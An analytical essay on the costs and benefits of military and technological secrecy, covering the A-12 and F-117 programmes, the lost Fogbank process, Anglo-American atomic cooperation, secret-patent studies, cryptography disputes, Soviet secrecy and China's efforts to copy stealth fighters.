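The brief presents one party's case, but the warning about weight is hard to dismiss. The firms' bid was also ambitious. Northrop, which was building the B-2, led a rival team that bid about 12 per cent more. The Navy's cost analysts attributed the difference mostly to inflation forecasts, bidding strategy and other business matters, though Northrop may also have known how hard the job would be.

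No court decided who was right. During the lawsuit, two witnesses accidentally revealed secrets that the lawyers were not cleared to hear, and Judge Hodges ended the inquiry into what the government had known. He noted that officials can track and recall a blueprint but not an idea. Without that inquiry, the government could not find out whether secrecy had damaged the programme. The Supreme Court's 2011 opinion, reproduced by FindLaw, left both sides where they had started. The government could not recover $1.35 billion in payments, and the firms could not collect the $1.2 billion that a lower court had once awarded them. They settled in 2014, 23 years after the cancellation.

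The missing information probably delayed the firms' work on weight and composites somewhat. It doesn't explain the fixed price, which left no room for unexpected costs, or the schedule, which allowed nine months between design and assembly when fourteen was normal. One Pentagon analyst also told Air & Space Forces Magazine that the two partners were unwilling to share technology with each other because they were competing for an Air Force fighter at the time. Opening the government's files would not have ended this commercial secrecy.

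### A billion-dollar overrun found in a day

There is better evidence that secrecy kept reviewers away from the A-12, because *The A-12 Cost Overrun* (Abba, 2026) is a first-hand account. Abba was a senior analyst in the Pentagon office that routinely checked the costs of large contracts, but the A-12's classification kept the office out. A colleague finally gained access on 26 March 1990 and reported the same day that the contract was a disaster. Gary Christle, the head of the office, went through the figures himself and told his superiors that costs would exceed the contract's ceiling by at least $1 billion.

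John Betti, the Pentagon's head of acquisition, heard this on 4 April. He considered Christle very knowledgeable but "a new kid on the block" on the A-12, and he preferred the assurances of the Navy and the contractors. Christle was new to the programme because secrecy had kept him away from the figures, and that gave Betti a reason to discount him. On 26 April Dick Cheney, the defence secretary, announced that the programme would continue. On 31 May the Navy ordered six more aircraft for $1.2 billion, according to the Department of Defense Inspector General's *Review of the A-12 Aircraft Program* (1991). The next day the contractors admitted that they could not meet the price, the schedule or some of the specifications.

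People with access had seen trouble earlier. In March and July 1989 a Navy cost analyst warned the programme manager that the contract could run as much as $200 million over its ceiling, but the manager reported a lower figure to his superiors. That autumn the Pentagon comptroller's staff estimated a $500 million overrun and a two-year delay. Their colleagues disagreed, and the warning went no further. Chester Paul Beach, the Navy lawyer who led the official inquiry, concluded that the existing controls could have revealed the problems if officials had used them properly. According to Abba, the inquiry also found that one admiral had suppressed bad cost news to avoid distracting a senior official from approving the next stage.

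Air & Space Forces Magazine nevertheless listed excessive secrecy among four causes of the failure, alongside protective Navy officials, a timid bureaucracy and optimistic contractors. Managers had dropped the standard reporting procedures, passed information by word of mouth and kept Cheney's own staff away. These causes worked together, because secrecy left the programme's supporters as the main source of news about it, and they had the most reason to be hopeful. With routine access, Abba's office would probably have produced the billion-dollar estimate months earlier, though Betti's reaction suggests that an early warning might not have been enough.

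Auditors also struggled to get into programmes other than the A-12. In *Special Access Programs* (1989), the GAO, the audit agency of the US Congress, reported that some of the bodies responsible for monitoring such programmes had difficulty getting timely access. Beach's team recommended fixing any gaps in oversight that security rules had created, and the Inspector General asked the defence secretary to take up the subject.

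### Weapons that planners don't know about

The secrecy around the F-117 put a strain on its pilots. Until the Pentagon unveiled the aircraft in November 1988, they flew it only at night, from a remote base at Tonopah in Nevada, so that nobody could photograph it. By day they practised in A-7 attack jets, which also served as a cover story. Most of them lived near Las Vegas, commuted to Tonopah by air each week and returned to normal hours at the weekend, so their bodies never fully adjusted to working at night. Two pilots died in night crashes, in 1986 and 1987. Fatigue and disorientation are the usual explanations, although neither is certain.

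Secrecy also made it difficult to use the F-117 with other forces. A regional commander whose staff have never heard of an aircraft can't choose targets for it, arrange tankers to refuel it or practise with it. A few cleared officers can add it to a plan at the last moment, as they nearly did for the Libyan raid of 1986, but the crews of other aircraft will not have trained with it. The Pentagon said it unveiled the F-117 partly so that the Air Force could fly it by day and include it fully in operational plans. The Air Force then had just over two years to do so before the Gulf War.

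Secrecy did more harm as the F-117 fleet grew. Hiding a few test aircraft did commanders little harm, because they could not have used them in a war anyway. By late 1988 the Air Force had about fifty F-117s, and keeping them out of ordinary planning wasted much of the capability it had paid for.

Commanders now face the same difficulty with satellites and other space systems. In January 2024 the Pentagon announced that Kathleen Hicks, the deputy defence secretary, had rewritten a roughly 20-year-old classification policy for space programmes. John Plumb, the assistant secretary for space policy, said the old rules had limited what the department could share within the American government, with allies and with industry. The new policy set minimum classification levels, so officials could move some information out of special access programmes to Top Secret or lower. A pilot or planner with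 an ordinary clearance could learn about a system without joining its compartment.

Plumb's criticism is credible because the Pentagon was describing a fault in its own rules. But the announcement included no estimate of the time or money lost. It also did not make the programmes public, and moving information from special access to Top Secret helps military planners far more than it helps outside engineers.

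### Fogbank

Skills can also disappear when only a small cleared group has them. Fogbank is a classified material in the W76, a warhead for the US Navy's submarine-launched missiles. The United States made it in the 1980s, stopped, and decided in 2000 to make it again so that old warheads could stay in service. By then, according to GAO's *Nuclear Weapons* (2009), nearly all the staff who knew the process had retired or left, few records of it existed, and workers had dismantled the plant except for a small pilot facility.

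The first refurbished W76 was due in September 2007 but was not ready until September 2008. Fogbank's problems cost $69 million:

| Purpose | Cost |
|---|---|
| Solving the production problems | $22 million |
| Developing a substitute material | $23 million |
| Keeping the warhead assembly plant on standby | $24 million |

The total was only about 2 per cent of the roughly $3.1 billion then planned for the W76 refurbishment. The Navy also had to replace ageing parts in its old warheads while it waited.

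The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which makes American warheads, denied that it had forgotten the recipe for Fogbank but conceded that retirements had complicated the job, in a statement reprinted in the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *NNSA FAQ on FOGBANK* (2009). An article in Los Alamos's own journal, quoted in The War Zone's *Fogbank Is Mysterious Material Used In Nukes*, went further. It said that most of the original staff were no longer available and that their successors had reconstructed the process from historical records.

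The same journal article reported that the original process had depended on an impurity in one of the raw materials, which the modern plant removed. The original workers had not known that the impurity mattered, so they could not have written that down, and better records would have helped only in other ways. The new team had to discover its importance by comparing old material with new.

Secrecy contributed indirectly to the trouble with Fogbank. NNSA will not say what the material is or does, so no university teaches the process and no private firm makes it for other customers. When the government closed its plant, nobody was left making it. Commercial alloys are rarely lost this way, because several firms usually make them. But secrecy doesn't prevent a government from keeping good classified records or training successors, and NNSA's predecessors had neglected both.

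GAO blamed poor management of a known risk. NNSA had recognised in 2000 that Fogbank would be difficult to make. It planned to open a new plant early, experiment in the pilot facility and develop a substitute, but did none of these properly. The plant started about a year late, partly because of a dispute over safety rules, and the first warhead was late by almost exactly as long. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation also judged that bad planning mattered at least as much as the loss of trained staff. Secrecy and poor records explain why NNSA had to relearn the process, but most of the delay and extra cost came from managing that work badly.

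NNSA was making good Fogbank by the spring of 2008, eight years after the decision to restart production. This supports the view that a competent organisation can recover lost tacit knowledge with time and effort. Los Alamos National Laboratory (2026) has since devoted an issue of its national security magazine to preserving and sharing weapons knowledge as well as protecting it.

### Shutting out Britain

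In September 1944 Winston Churchill and Franklin Roosevelt agreed at Hyde Park, New York, that full atomic collaboration should continue after Japan's defeat unless both governments decided to end it. *Dissenting Visions* (Roitto, 2015), a study of British atomic policy, quotes the agreement and traces how collaboration broke down within two years. The Atomic Energy Act of August 1946, or McMahon Act, barred American officials from sharing nuclear weapons information with any other country, including Britain.

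Secrecy within the American government contributed to the break in atomic cooperation with Britain in 1946. Roosevelt and Churchill had kept their wartime agreements so quiet that the members of Congress who wrote the Atomic Energy Act did not know about them. American officials could not find their own copy of the Hyde Park agreement, apparently because a clerk thought "tube alloys", its code name for the bomb, had something to do with ships and filed it with naval papers. Senator Brien McMahon later told Churchill that there would have been no such act if Congress had seen the agreements. He may have been generous in hindsight, since Roitto argues that the Americans were reluctant to continue cooperating anyway and seem to have used their atomic advantage to strengthen their position after the war. Roitto also finds that repeated changes in British policy contributed to the failure.

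American secrecy meant that Britain spent time, money and scarce engineers repeating work the United States had already done. Britain built its own reactors, plutonium works and enrichment plant, and tested its first bomb in 1952. It then spent several more years developing a hydrogen bomb, which it tested successfully in 1957. The two countries resumed full cooperation under an agreement signed in July 1958. Britain soon adopted an American design for its main hydrogen bomb, which left much of its own design work unused.

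The United States lost less than Britain, because it was ahead in most areas. But it gave up the help of British scientists who had worked at Los Alamos, and it still needed British cooperation to buy uranium from the Belgian Congo. In 1948 it offered Britain a limited exchange of information, partly to secure a larger share of the ore. After 1958 it also obtained several tonnes of British plutonium in exchange for enriched uranium and tritium, a form of hydrogen used in nuclear weapons. When the two countries compared designs in 1958, Edward Teller reportedly remarked that the laws of physics evidently worked on both sides of the Atlantic. The two countries had made many of the same discoveries separately, each at its own expense.

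In return the United States kept a lead of five to seven years over an ally it had little reason to outpace. The best argument for the act is that British secrets repeatedly reached Moscow. Klaus Fuchs and Donald Maclean both spied for the Soviet Union, and Maclean handled atomic matters at the British embassy in Washington until 1948. When Fuchs confessed in 1950, talks on restoring cooperation collapsed. A closer partnership might have given the Soviet Union better information about the hydrogen bomb. But Fuchs did his main damage before the act passed, and an agreement limited to a few vetted people could have reduced the remaining danger without making Britain start again.

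### The case for the Skunk Works

Defenders of closed programmes point to Lockheed's Skunk Works, which built the U-2 spy plane and, much later, the F-117 stealth aircraft. Kelly Johnson kept its teams very small, gave one manager nearly full control, required few reports and restricted outsiders' access. The U-2 flew in August 1955, about eight months after Johnson got the go-ahead. Have Blue, the F-117's prototype, took less than two years from contract to first flight.

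Most of Johnson's methods, such as a small team, a strong manager and little paperwork, don't require secrecy. But secrecy made them easier to use, since few officials had the clearance to demand meetings or changes. The A-12's managers also used secrecy to limit outside demands, and it helped them hide bad news. At Lockheed's Skunk Works, customers followed the work closely and could cancel it, and designers worked a short walk from the factory floor. Hiring Lockheed as a subcontractor did not reproduce this arrangement on the A-12, whose main contractors, General Dynamics and McDonnell Douglas, worked in different cities and planned to assemble the aircraft in a third.

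Have Blue was also an easier assignment than the A-12. It only had to prove that a stealthy shape could fly, so Lockheed borrowed engines, flight controls and landing gear from existing aircraft. The A-12 had to carry weapons, survive carrier landings and go into mass production. People remember the Skunk Works for its successes, but it also spent part of the 1950s on a hydrogen-fuelled spy plane that never flew.

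Light paperwork also carried risks. In 1986 government auditors found that Lockheed had poor control over classified documents in a special access programme (GAO, *Information Security*, 1986). Compartmentation had also nearly kept Lockheed's Skunk Works out of stealth, because DARPA's staff did not know about the unit's secret work for the CIA.

A closed team can therefore be faster when it already has most of the knowledge it needs and is building a prototype for a customer who checks on it. Have Blue met both conditions in 1976. The advantage disappears when the work depends on discoveries in other compartments, when several firms have to build the product, or when thousands of people must learn to use and maintain it. The F-117 had reached that stage by 1988, and even the Air Force, which had the most to lose from exposing it, was better off giving more people access.

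## What secrecy does to a nation's wider research

Secrecy can also slow researchers who have no part in weapons programmes, because they can't build on inventions they have never heard of. The best evidence comes from patent applications that the American government ordered inventors to keep secret. Two studies, one of the Second World War and one of the 1980s and 1990s, found that fewer related inventions followed when an invention stayed secret for several years. Some American weapons scientists argued that the country would do better to publish nearly everything, but their evidence was weaker.

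### The secret patents of the Second World War

In July 1940 Congress allowed the Patent Office to order an applicant to keep an invention secret if disclosing it might harm defence. The inventor could not then publish the idea or sell anything that revealed it, and had no patent because the office stopped examining the application. The office issued about 11,200 of these orders during the war, on roughly one application in 25. On 30 November 1945 it lifted nearly all the remaining orders, leaving fewer than 800 in force, most of them on nuclear energy.

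Gross (2022), in *The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation*, used this mass release to measure the orders' effects. He identified 8,475 of the secret applications from government archives and excluded the Manhattan Project's patents, which stayed secret after 1945. His main measure was citations, the references in later patents to earlier ones. Patent examiners added most of these, so a citation shows that two inventions were closely related, not that the later inventor had read about the earlier one.

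Officials had picked out the more important inventions for secrecy, so simply comparing secret patents with ordinary ones would mislead. Secret patents eventually received about two and a half more citations than others of the same type and year, on an average of fewer than five. Gross therefore measured this gap for each filing year and checked whether it changed as the period of secrecy grew shorter. A secrecy order on an application filed in 1940 typically delayed the patent by about two and a half years, while an order on one filed in 1945 added little delay because the war was nearly over.

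It did change for inventors and firms without a wartime research contract. Gross estimated that, relative to ordinary patents of the same year, their secret patents from 1945 were about 13 percentage points more likely to be cited at least once than those from 1940, and received about 1.65 times as many citations. He found no such pattern among applications that officials had considered making secret but did not, so the subject matter probably doesn't explain the result.

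The missing citations would mainly have come from patents filed three or four years after the secret one. Later inventions were about equally likely to cite patents with long and short periods of secrecy, so a round of follow-up work seems never to have been done, but the original inventions were not permanently forgotten. Wartime research contractors showed no loss, perhaps partly because they could ask permission to share a secret invention with reliable partners.

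### Firms that changed direction

Gross also examined whether firms returned to a field after officials made their work there secret. His sample was firms and other patent holders that had patented in a field before the war and received at least one secrecy order in it. The table shows how much less likely they were to patent in the field again if all their wartime applications there were secret than if almost none were.

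| Period | All | No wartime research contract | Fewer than 20 patents before 1940 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1946–50 | 27 points | 40 points | 67 points |
| 1951–55 | 30 points | 38 points | 65 points |
| 1956–60 | 25 points | 26 points | 40 points |

Most of the effect came from firms with a very high share of secret applications. Some firms, especially small ones that worked in a single field, stopped patenting for a time.

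Patent records can't show whether these firms stopped inventing or only stopped applying for patents. Gross thinks many did change their research. If they had only switched from patents to trade secrets, he would expect the effect to be strongest among large firms, but they were less affected. Once a small firm had moved its engineers and equipment to another field, returning would have been expensive.

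Secrecy also kept products off the market. Gross searched the catalogues of Du Pont, then the largest American chemical manufacturer, for 572 new chemical terms from wartime patents. About a tenth of the terms from ordinary patents appeared in the catalogues, but almost none of the terms from secret patents appeared in 1944 or 1946. By 1949 the difference had disappeared. The search covered only one company, and customers may have been able to buy a different product that did the same job.

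The orders seem to have kept technology out of print, as intended. Gross traced 1,143 new technical word stems from the titles of wartime patents. Before 1945, authors used words from secret patents no more than words from ordinary ones. In 1945, use of the words from secret patents jumped, both in other patents and in the books Google has scanned, and stayed higher. The words included "radar" and "penicillin", according to Gross.

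Those words might have stayed out of print even without the patent orders, because wartime classification covered much of the same work. Published words are also weak evidence of what spies such as Fuchs had passed on.

### From wartime to peacetime

The wartime data extend past 1945 and show that a few years of secrecy could affect a firm's choices for another fifteen. They are a poorer guide to the effects of later secrecy orders, because the Patent Office issued them far less often. From 2005 to 2015 it issued 1,171 orders among 5.8 million applications, about one in 5,000. Few firms could have had enough secret applications to abandon a field as a result.

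It is also unclear how much total American invention suffered during the war. The fields with the most secrecy orders grew quickly both before and after the war. Gross could not tell whether they would have grown faster without the orders, because no comparable group of fields was without them.

Congress made the power permanent in the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951. Patent Office staff compare new applications with a list of sensitive subjects and send possible matches to defence agencies, which decide whether to request an order. The current list is secret, but Nestor (2026) notes in *Dubiously Constitutional, Partially Obsolete* that the 1971 version, which the government later released, included inflatable boats and solar generators. An order lasts a year, but agencies can renew it indefinitely, and an inventor who breaks it risks prison. Inventors can claim compensation, though a House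 committee concluded in 1980 that this right was "more illusory than real".

*Do patents enable disclosure?* (de Rassenfosse, Pellegrino and Raiteri, 2024) is the best study of the peacetime law. It covers 2,542 secret patents filed between 1982 and 2000 that the government had since released. Nobody can cite a patent while it is secret, so the study examines the older patents that each secret invention had built on. It compares these with others of the same type and year that had been cited equally often until then, but where the next patent known to build on them was an ordinary one. If secrecy did no harm, later inventors should have continued to build on both groups at about the same rate.

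When a patent was kept secret for at least three years, the older patents it built on received about 1.35 fewer citations during that time, on an average of 3.3, a fall of 41 per cent. A different statistical method gave a fall of 29 per cent. The shortfall was still there five years after the secret patent was released. Secrecy orders lasting less than a year had no measurable effect, as expected, because the patent office at that time published no application until it granted the patent, which usually took about two years.

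Some of the missing inventions may exist but be secret themselves, since work close to a secret invention may receive its own secrecy order. De Rassenfosse and colleagues tested this by counting only citations from firms without defence contracts, which are less likely to receive orders. The fall was even larger for those firms, which suggests that much of it is real. The 41 per cent fall applies only to the narrow lines of work around secret patents, not to American research as a whole.

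Aftergood's *Invention Secrecy Activity* counts 6,471 invention secrecy orders in force at the end of September 2024. Agencies had requested 356 new ones in the year to that date, up from 125 the year before, and the Navy accounted for almost half. A video on patent law, *Your patent sucks*, puts the total a year later at 6,543. Most orders cover inventions by the government or its contractors. Only 18 of the orders issued in fiscal 2025 were imposed on private inventors, and none were in fiscal 2024. An order can badly hurt a private inventor, but too few receive one to slow American research much.

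### The weapons scientists' case for openness

A Defense Science Board task force doubted in 1970 that secrets last more than a few years. It proposed cutting the amount of classified technical information by perhaps 90 per cent, arguing that officials could then protect the remaining secrets better. Each secret would have an expiry date, usually one to five years away, which officials could extend only with clear evidence. Some members leaned towards complete openness, but the task force thought the country would not accept it.

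Its members were also worried because laboratories doing highly classified work were finding it harder to recruit the best scientists. One member predicted that within a decade American weapons research would be "little better than mediocre". He was wrong, at least about aircraft, since Have Blue flew in 1977. The Vietnam War was also turning many academics against military work in 1970, so less secrecy might not have brought them back.

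The task force gave three examples of open research that had done well. The American lead in microwave electronics and computers grew greatly after the government released its wartime research in 1946. Work on civilian nuclear reactors sped up after declassification in the mid-1950s, and transistors developed quickly through mostly open research. The first two examples are more useful than comparisons between different fields because they follow the same technology before and after it became public. But other conditions changed too. Engineers returned to civilian firms in 1946, and a 1954 law opened nuclear power to private companies at about the same time as declassification.

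Edward Teller, a member of the task force, went further. Teller (1973), *Kicking the Secrecy Habit*, urged the United States to abandon all scientific and technical secrecy, even if nobody else did. By 1982 he wanted to keep secrets for one year, with rare exceptions approved by the president. He wrote in Reason's *The Secrecy Charade* that the United States led in high-technology industry, where work was fairly open, but that the Soviet Union was probably ahead in the secret military fields. He thought Soviet scientists probably knew secrets that Americans would discover only in the next three years.

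Commercial demand explains much of this contrast. IBM had to keep improving its computers to hold its customers, while only governments buy nuclear warheads. The Soviet Union also gave its bomb much higher priority than its civilian computers. Nuclear weapons left less room for a long lead, too, because a country with reliable hydrogen bombs gains little from a slightly better one, whereas buyers kept finding uses for faster computers.

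Commercial demand depended partly on openness, however. IBM could not have sold so many computers without publishing manuals, and outsiders could not have written programs for machines they knew nothing about, so secrecy would have made the market much smaller. Teller was right that openness helped American computing, but the size of the lead doesn't show how much it helped.

Teller was wrong about some of the secret fields. When he wrote in 1982, the United States led in both stealth aircraft and quiet submarines. He also had a reason to want more disclosure, because he was promoting new weapons for missile defense and complained that secrecy kept the public from getting a proper explanation of them.

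Fusion research, one of Teller's own examples, is a useful test because it had no customers. The United States declassified its work on fusion with magnetic fields in 1958, after the Soviet physicist Igor Kurchatov disclosed some of his country's results. By 1973 Teller considered a Soviet design, the tokamak, the most promising route to a reactor. Openness had given Americans a better design than their own but not a lead, a benefit that is easy to miss when comparing only who leads and who follows.

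### The dispute over academic cryptography

Openness was harder to defend in cryptography, because a short paper could end a codebreaking lead. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a proposed treaty, reports that government agencies have imposed hundreds of secrecy orders on cryptography patents. It cites the 1951 Act as a precedent for restricting AI research.

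In July 1977 an NSA employee, Joseph Meyer, warned the IEEE, an engineering society, that researchers might break arms-export law by presenting cryptography papers at international meetings. He apparently wrote on his own initiative. That October, Martin Hellman, a Stanford professor, presented his students' work for them at a conference because the university's lawyers thought the students would be more exposed to prosecution than he would.

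In 1978 the US government imposed secrecy orders on a cipher device by George Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee, and on a voice scrambler that a group of private inventors wanted to sell to the public. Both cases reached the newspapers, and officials withdrew the orders within months.

Bobby Inman, the NSA's director, then looked for a compromise with the universities. In 1981 a study group of academics and NSA representatives recommended that researchers voluntarily send papers to the agency before publication. Researchers could ignore the agency's advice. Davida, a member of the group, dissented because he saw no need for even voluntary restraint.

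Inman had a real problem, but restrictions on Americans could not have solved it for long, because the main published attacks on DES later came from Israel and Japan. Tighter rules would mainly have weakened public research in the United States.

### The line around basic research

The Reagan administration was meanwhile worried about Soviet access to American science in general. In August 1982 researchers withdrew more than a hundred unclassified papers from an optics conference in San Diego because the Defense Department objected. The National Academies panel on scientific communication, led by Dale Corson, a former president of Cornell University, was then finishing its work. It published what became known as the Corson report that autumn.

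Having found little evidence that open science had harmed security, the panel recommended leaving university research unrestricted unless the technology met all of four conditions:

- It was developing rapidly, with a short path from basic science to use.
- It had direct military uses, or had both civilian and military uses and involved production techniques.
- It would give the Soviet Union a significant military benefit soon.
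- The United States was the only source, or the other sources were friendly countries with equally secure controls.

Most university work would fail at least one of these tests. The last test is especially hard to meet, because secrecy isn't justified if a rival could get the same information from a country with weaker controls.

In September 1985 President Reagan signed National Security Decision Directive 189 (NSDD-189), which adopted a similar approach. It called for leaving the results of fundamental research unrestricted "to the maximum extent possible" and using classification where national security required control. Fundamental research meant basic and applied work whose results scientists ordinarily publish, as opposed to industrial development, design and production. Officials were not supposed to create a middle category of sensitive but unclassified science. The directive left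 existing laws in place, so export controls could still apply in some cases.

This was close to the line the Defense Science Board had recommended in 1970. It works well when years of engineering separate a published idea from a weapon, as with Ufimtsev's theory and the F-117. It offers less protection in fields like codebreaking, where the published result may itself be the capability.

### Soviet secrecy at its extreme

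The Soviet government kept far more secret than the American one, and the economic historian Mark Harrison has measured some of the work this created. In *Secret Leviathan* (2023), he uses the archives of the KGB in Soviet Lithuania to show that roughly a third of the office's paperwork was for keeping track of secret papers. Clerks had to register each document, record who had seen it and certify its destruction. The registers were also secret, so clerks had to track them in the same way.

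A secret-police office handles more secrets than an ordinary factory or research institute, so the figure of a third is probably near the top of the range. The figure also measures paperwork rather than lost output. But civilian and military institutions across the country followed similar rules, which took up time their scientists and managers could have spent on other work.

Harrison's study of Soviet labour camps shows how secrecy could obstruct even routine business. After the government tightened its secrecy laws in 1947, the location of a camp became a closely guarded state secret. By 1949 camp officials could hardly order supplies or deal with a bank without disclosing their address. They spent years looking for a solution and settled for improvised exceptions.

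Secrecy also left Soviet leaders poorly informed about their own country. In May 1989 Mikhail Gorbachev announced that the defence budget was 77.3 billion roubles, nearly four times the figure his government had published. Harrison argues that officials had divided the information so thoroughly that hardly anyone could have worked out the true cost of the armed forces. Secrecy was only one of the Soviet economy's problems, and nobody has separated its effect on research from that of central planning. But secrecy helps explain why teams of Soviet computer designers could repeat each other's work without knowing it.

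## Which features made secrecy last

The table lists the length of each lead separately from the part due to secrecy, meaning the years the leader would have lost by publishing everything at the start. The two are separate because the American lead in computers outlasted its secrets, while GCHQ kept its work on public-key cryptography secret from 1970 to 1997 without gaining a lead. An asterisk marks an uncertain figure.

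| Case | What was secret | How it got out | Absorption time | Length of lead | Years secrecy can claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nene jet engine | Alloy and manufacturing methods | Britain sold 55 engines | just under 3 years | about 5 years* | none; refusing the sale might have kept 2* |
| IBM System/360 | Very little | Manuals on open sale | 5 to 6 years | about 7 years | almost none |
| Atomic bomb | Design | Spies, by 1945 | 4 years | 4 years | none; perfect secrecy might have added 2 to 3* |
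| Hydrogen bomb | Design | No proven leak | – | 1 or 3 years | 3 at most* |
| Stealth aircraft | Shapes, materials and, at first, existence | Unveiling, a wreck, an engineer, stolen files | 19 years from the wreck* | 35 years (13 from the F-22) | a few* |
| Reading Soviet ciphers | That the Americans could do it | A Soviet agent | short | ended in 1948, start unclear | nearly all |
| Differential cryptanalysis | The method | Independent rediscovery | close to zero | about 16 years over published research | nearly all* |
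| Crypto AG's rigged machines | The owners and the weakness | Journalists, after earlier warnings | short | 48 years of access | nearly all |
| Tracking Soviet submarines | How well it worked | The Walker spy ring | about 10 to 17 years | about 20 years* | 6 to 10* |

Some of these figures depend on the dates chosen. The Nene's five years are counted from its first test to Soviet mass production, which makes Britain's lead look longer. For submarines, Cote calls 1960 to 1980 the American "Happy Time" and the next decade one of "Acoustic Parity".

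Secrecy can explain most of the lead in the codebreaking cases, where a rival could act on the information almost at once. Stealth had the longest lead over a rival's own version of a weapon, at 35 years, but secrecy can explain only a few of those years.

### Stolen plans and the industry to use them

Absorption times in the table range from almost nothing to nearly two decades. Gilli and Gilli (2019), in *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet*, argue that these times have grown because weapons have become much more complex. Copying saves a follower time only if its industry can easily turn foreign designs into working weapons and the leader's know-how spreads easily. They think both conditions held around 1900 but neither holds for today's most advanced weapons.

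A combat aircraft had hundreds of components in the 1930s, tens of thousands in the 1950s and about 300,000 in the 2010s. The number of possible clashes grows much faster than the number of parts. Five hundred parts make about 125,000 pairs, while 300,000 parts make 45 billion, although most pairs never affect each other.

Software has grown even faster, from 1,000 lines of code in the F-4 fighter of 1958 to 5.6 million in the F-35. *Is China Ahead of America in Next-Generation Unmanned Aircraft?* (Gilli and Gilli, 2018) gives 5.9 defects per 1,000 lines as an example of a fairly low error rate. At that rate, the F-35 would contain about 33,000 defects. A thief who copied the code would still need people who could find and fix the defects.

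Their example of easy copying is HMS *Dreadnought*, the British battleship of 1906 that made every existing battleship obsolete. Germany had little more than a decade of experience building modern warships, and its naval chief, Alfred von Tirpitz, had obstructed research on the turbines that such a ship needed. Germany still matched the *Dreadnought* in three to five years, partly by drawing on its civilian industry. German firms were making good turbines by 1910 or 1911, and six inches of armour from the steelmaker Krupp resisted shells about as well as eight inches of British plate. At the Battle of Jutland in 1916, 2.45 per cent of British shells hit their targets, as did 2.3 per cent of German ones.

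China's attempt to match the F-22 went much more slowly. China started work on a stealth fighter in the late 1990s and officially commissioned the J-20 in 2017. It took about twenty years, about as long as the Americans took to develop the F-22, even though Chinese hackers had stolen some fifty terabytes of data, including stealth fighter designs. China spent about $22 billion on military jet engines between 2010 and 2015, but the engine intended for the J-20 exploded in a ground test in 2015.

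The J-20 was also only modestly cheaper than the F-22, despite how much China had stolen. Gilli and Gilli cite estimates of $100–120 million for each J-20 and $143 million for each F-22. They put the saving at 14 to 20 per cent, but those prices imply 16 to 30 per cent.

However, China started further behind than Germany. Germany was already building battleships, if inferior ones, while China's experience in the 1990s was largely with Soviet fighter designs of the 1950s and 1960s. This must explain some of the difference between five years and twenty, but two cases can't show how much.

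Gilli and Gilli have better evidence in the F-22 itself. The United States stopped making it in 2011, and six years later the Air Force studied the cost of restarting production. It estimated $10 billion, about a quarter of the price of the 194 new aircraft it considered. Some of that money would have gone on new tools and suppliers rather than on replacing lost skills, but the United States would have faced this cost even though it was copying its own aircraft and had all the drawings.

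### The critics and the reply

Mauro Gilli told Gady, a journalist at The Diplomat, in an interview that China had been working on this type of engine since the 1980s. More money could not buy the experience its engineers lacked. Gilli was answering the most common objection, raised by political scientists, that a sufficiently determined state will succeed.

Before the article appeared, Michael Horowitz, a political scientist, had written that specific technologies are not hard to copy and had warned that closer ties with commercial industry could make military technology "lootable". Gilli and Gilli replied in the article that commercial skills no longer transfer so easily. Car makers could build aircraft and tanks in the First World War because they used the same machine tools, but military jet engines now need machines more precise than any commercial firm owns. Horowitz and Shahryar Pasandideh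 later disputed the article in the same journal, and Gilli and Gilli responded (Horowitz, Pasandideh and colleagues (2019), in *Correspondence*).

The answer about commercial skills is convincing for engines and stealth coatings, but less so for the electronics and software that civilian and military products increasingly share.

Robert Farley, another political scientist, thought the argument could overturn accepted ideas about how military technology spreads. He wrote in The Diplomat's *Is China's Path to Military Parity With the US* (2019) that, if the argument is right, the advantage of moving first may be growing. But he also pointed out that China was ahead of every country except the United States in stealth. Gilli and Gilli replied in The Diplomat's *China’s Rise and Modern Military Technology* that being second-best may be worth little in a contest between aircraft and radar, because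 a couple of loose fasteners can reveal an aircraft to radar. That test is too strict, because a second-best stealth fighter can still threaten tankers, radar aircraft and older fighters.

### Chinese aircraft since 2019

China has since built stealth fighters in large numbers. Open-source trackers estimate that it has about 500 J-20s (Balestrieri 2026, *China Has an Estimated 500 J-20 Stealth Fighters*), while the United States built 187 F-22s. A second type, the J-35A, entered service in mid-2025, and a year later China was giving it stronger engines and better sensors (El Español 2026, *China moderniza el caza J-35A tras solo un año en servicio*). China has also launched a J-35 from the aircraft carrier *Fujian* by electromagnetic catapult. Before that, only the United States had launched stealth fighters from a carrier by catapult.

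Engines are still the weak point. An upgraded J-20A flew at a rehearsal for the Zhuhai air show on 4 December 2026, four years after observers first saw a prototype (Newdick, *China’s Upgraded J-20A Stealth Fighter Makes Its Zhuhai Debut*, 2026). That day, almost 16 years after the J-20's first flight, Jutarnji list's *FOTO Analitičari su ovo dugo čekali* (2026) still called the change to the Chinese-made WS-15 engine a key question.

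China could hardly have produced 500 aircraft without solving many of the manufacturing problems that Gilli and Gilli described. It is harder to tell whether the J-20 has caught up in quality. In 2018 they warned that nobody can learn anything about an aircraft's sensors or software from a photograph. The same warning applies to claims that the J-20's are poor. They based their own low opinion of its electronics on reported trouble with its flight-control software, which is indirect evidence.

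Theft evidently helped China. According to The National Interest's *Stolen Secrets*, the US Air Force concluded in 2016 that the files taken by Su Bin's group had saved China money and much research time, although many were unclassified. *US F-35 supply-chain leaks aiding and abetting China's rival J-35* (Honrada, 2026) makes a similar case about the newer J-35. *Leapfrogs and Shortcuts* (Reynolds, 2024) examined three Chinese thefts of American military technology between the 1980s and the early 2010s. In all three, stealing saved time and money, but the results never performed as well as the originals. Reynolds, an Air Force major, chose only these three cases, all from before the J-20 entered service.

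The evidence since 2019 supports a weaker version of the original argument. Complexity delayed China by many years, but China still built a large stealth force within a decade of the first J-20 entering service.

Complexity also makes it less important to guard the plans, because a rival that obtains them still needs a long time to learn to build the weapon. If Gilli and Gilli are right, the most damaging leaks about a fighter are those that show how to detect or defeat it, because a rival can use that information without learning to build one.

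### Use that gives nothing away

Reading an intercepted message leaves no mark on it, and a hydrophone on the seabed makes no sound. None of the four secrets in the table that concern listening ended through ordinary use. Spies gave away two, published research caught up with a third, and journalists exposed Crypto AG.

Acting on intercepted intelligence puts a secret at greater risk than collecting it. Reagan's remarks about Libya in 1986 gave Crypto AG's customers good reason to doubt their machines. Weapons are even more exposed, because the people they are used against can observe them. Hiroshima proved to the Soviet government that the bomb worked, and Serbian crews learned how the F-117 operated by watching it.

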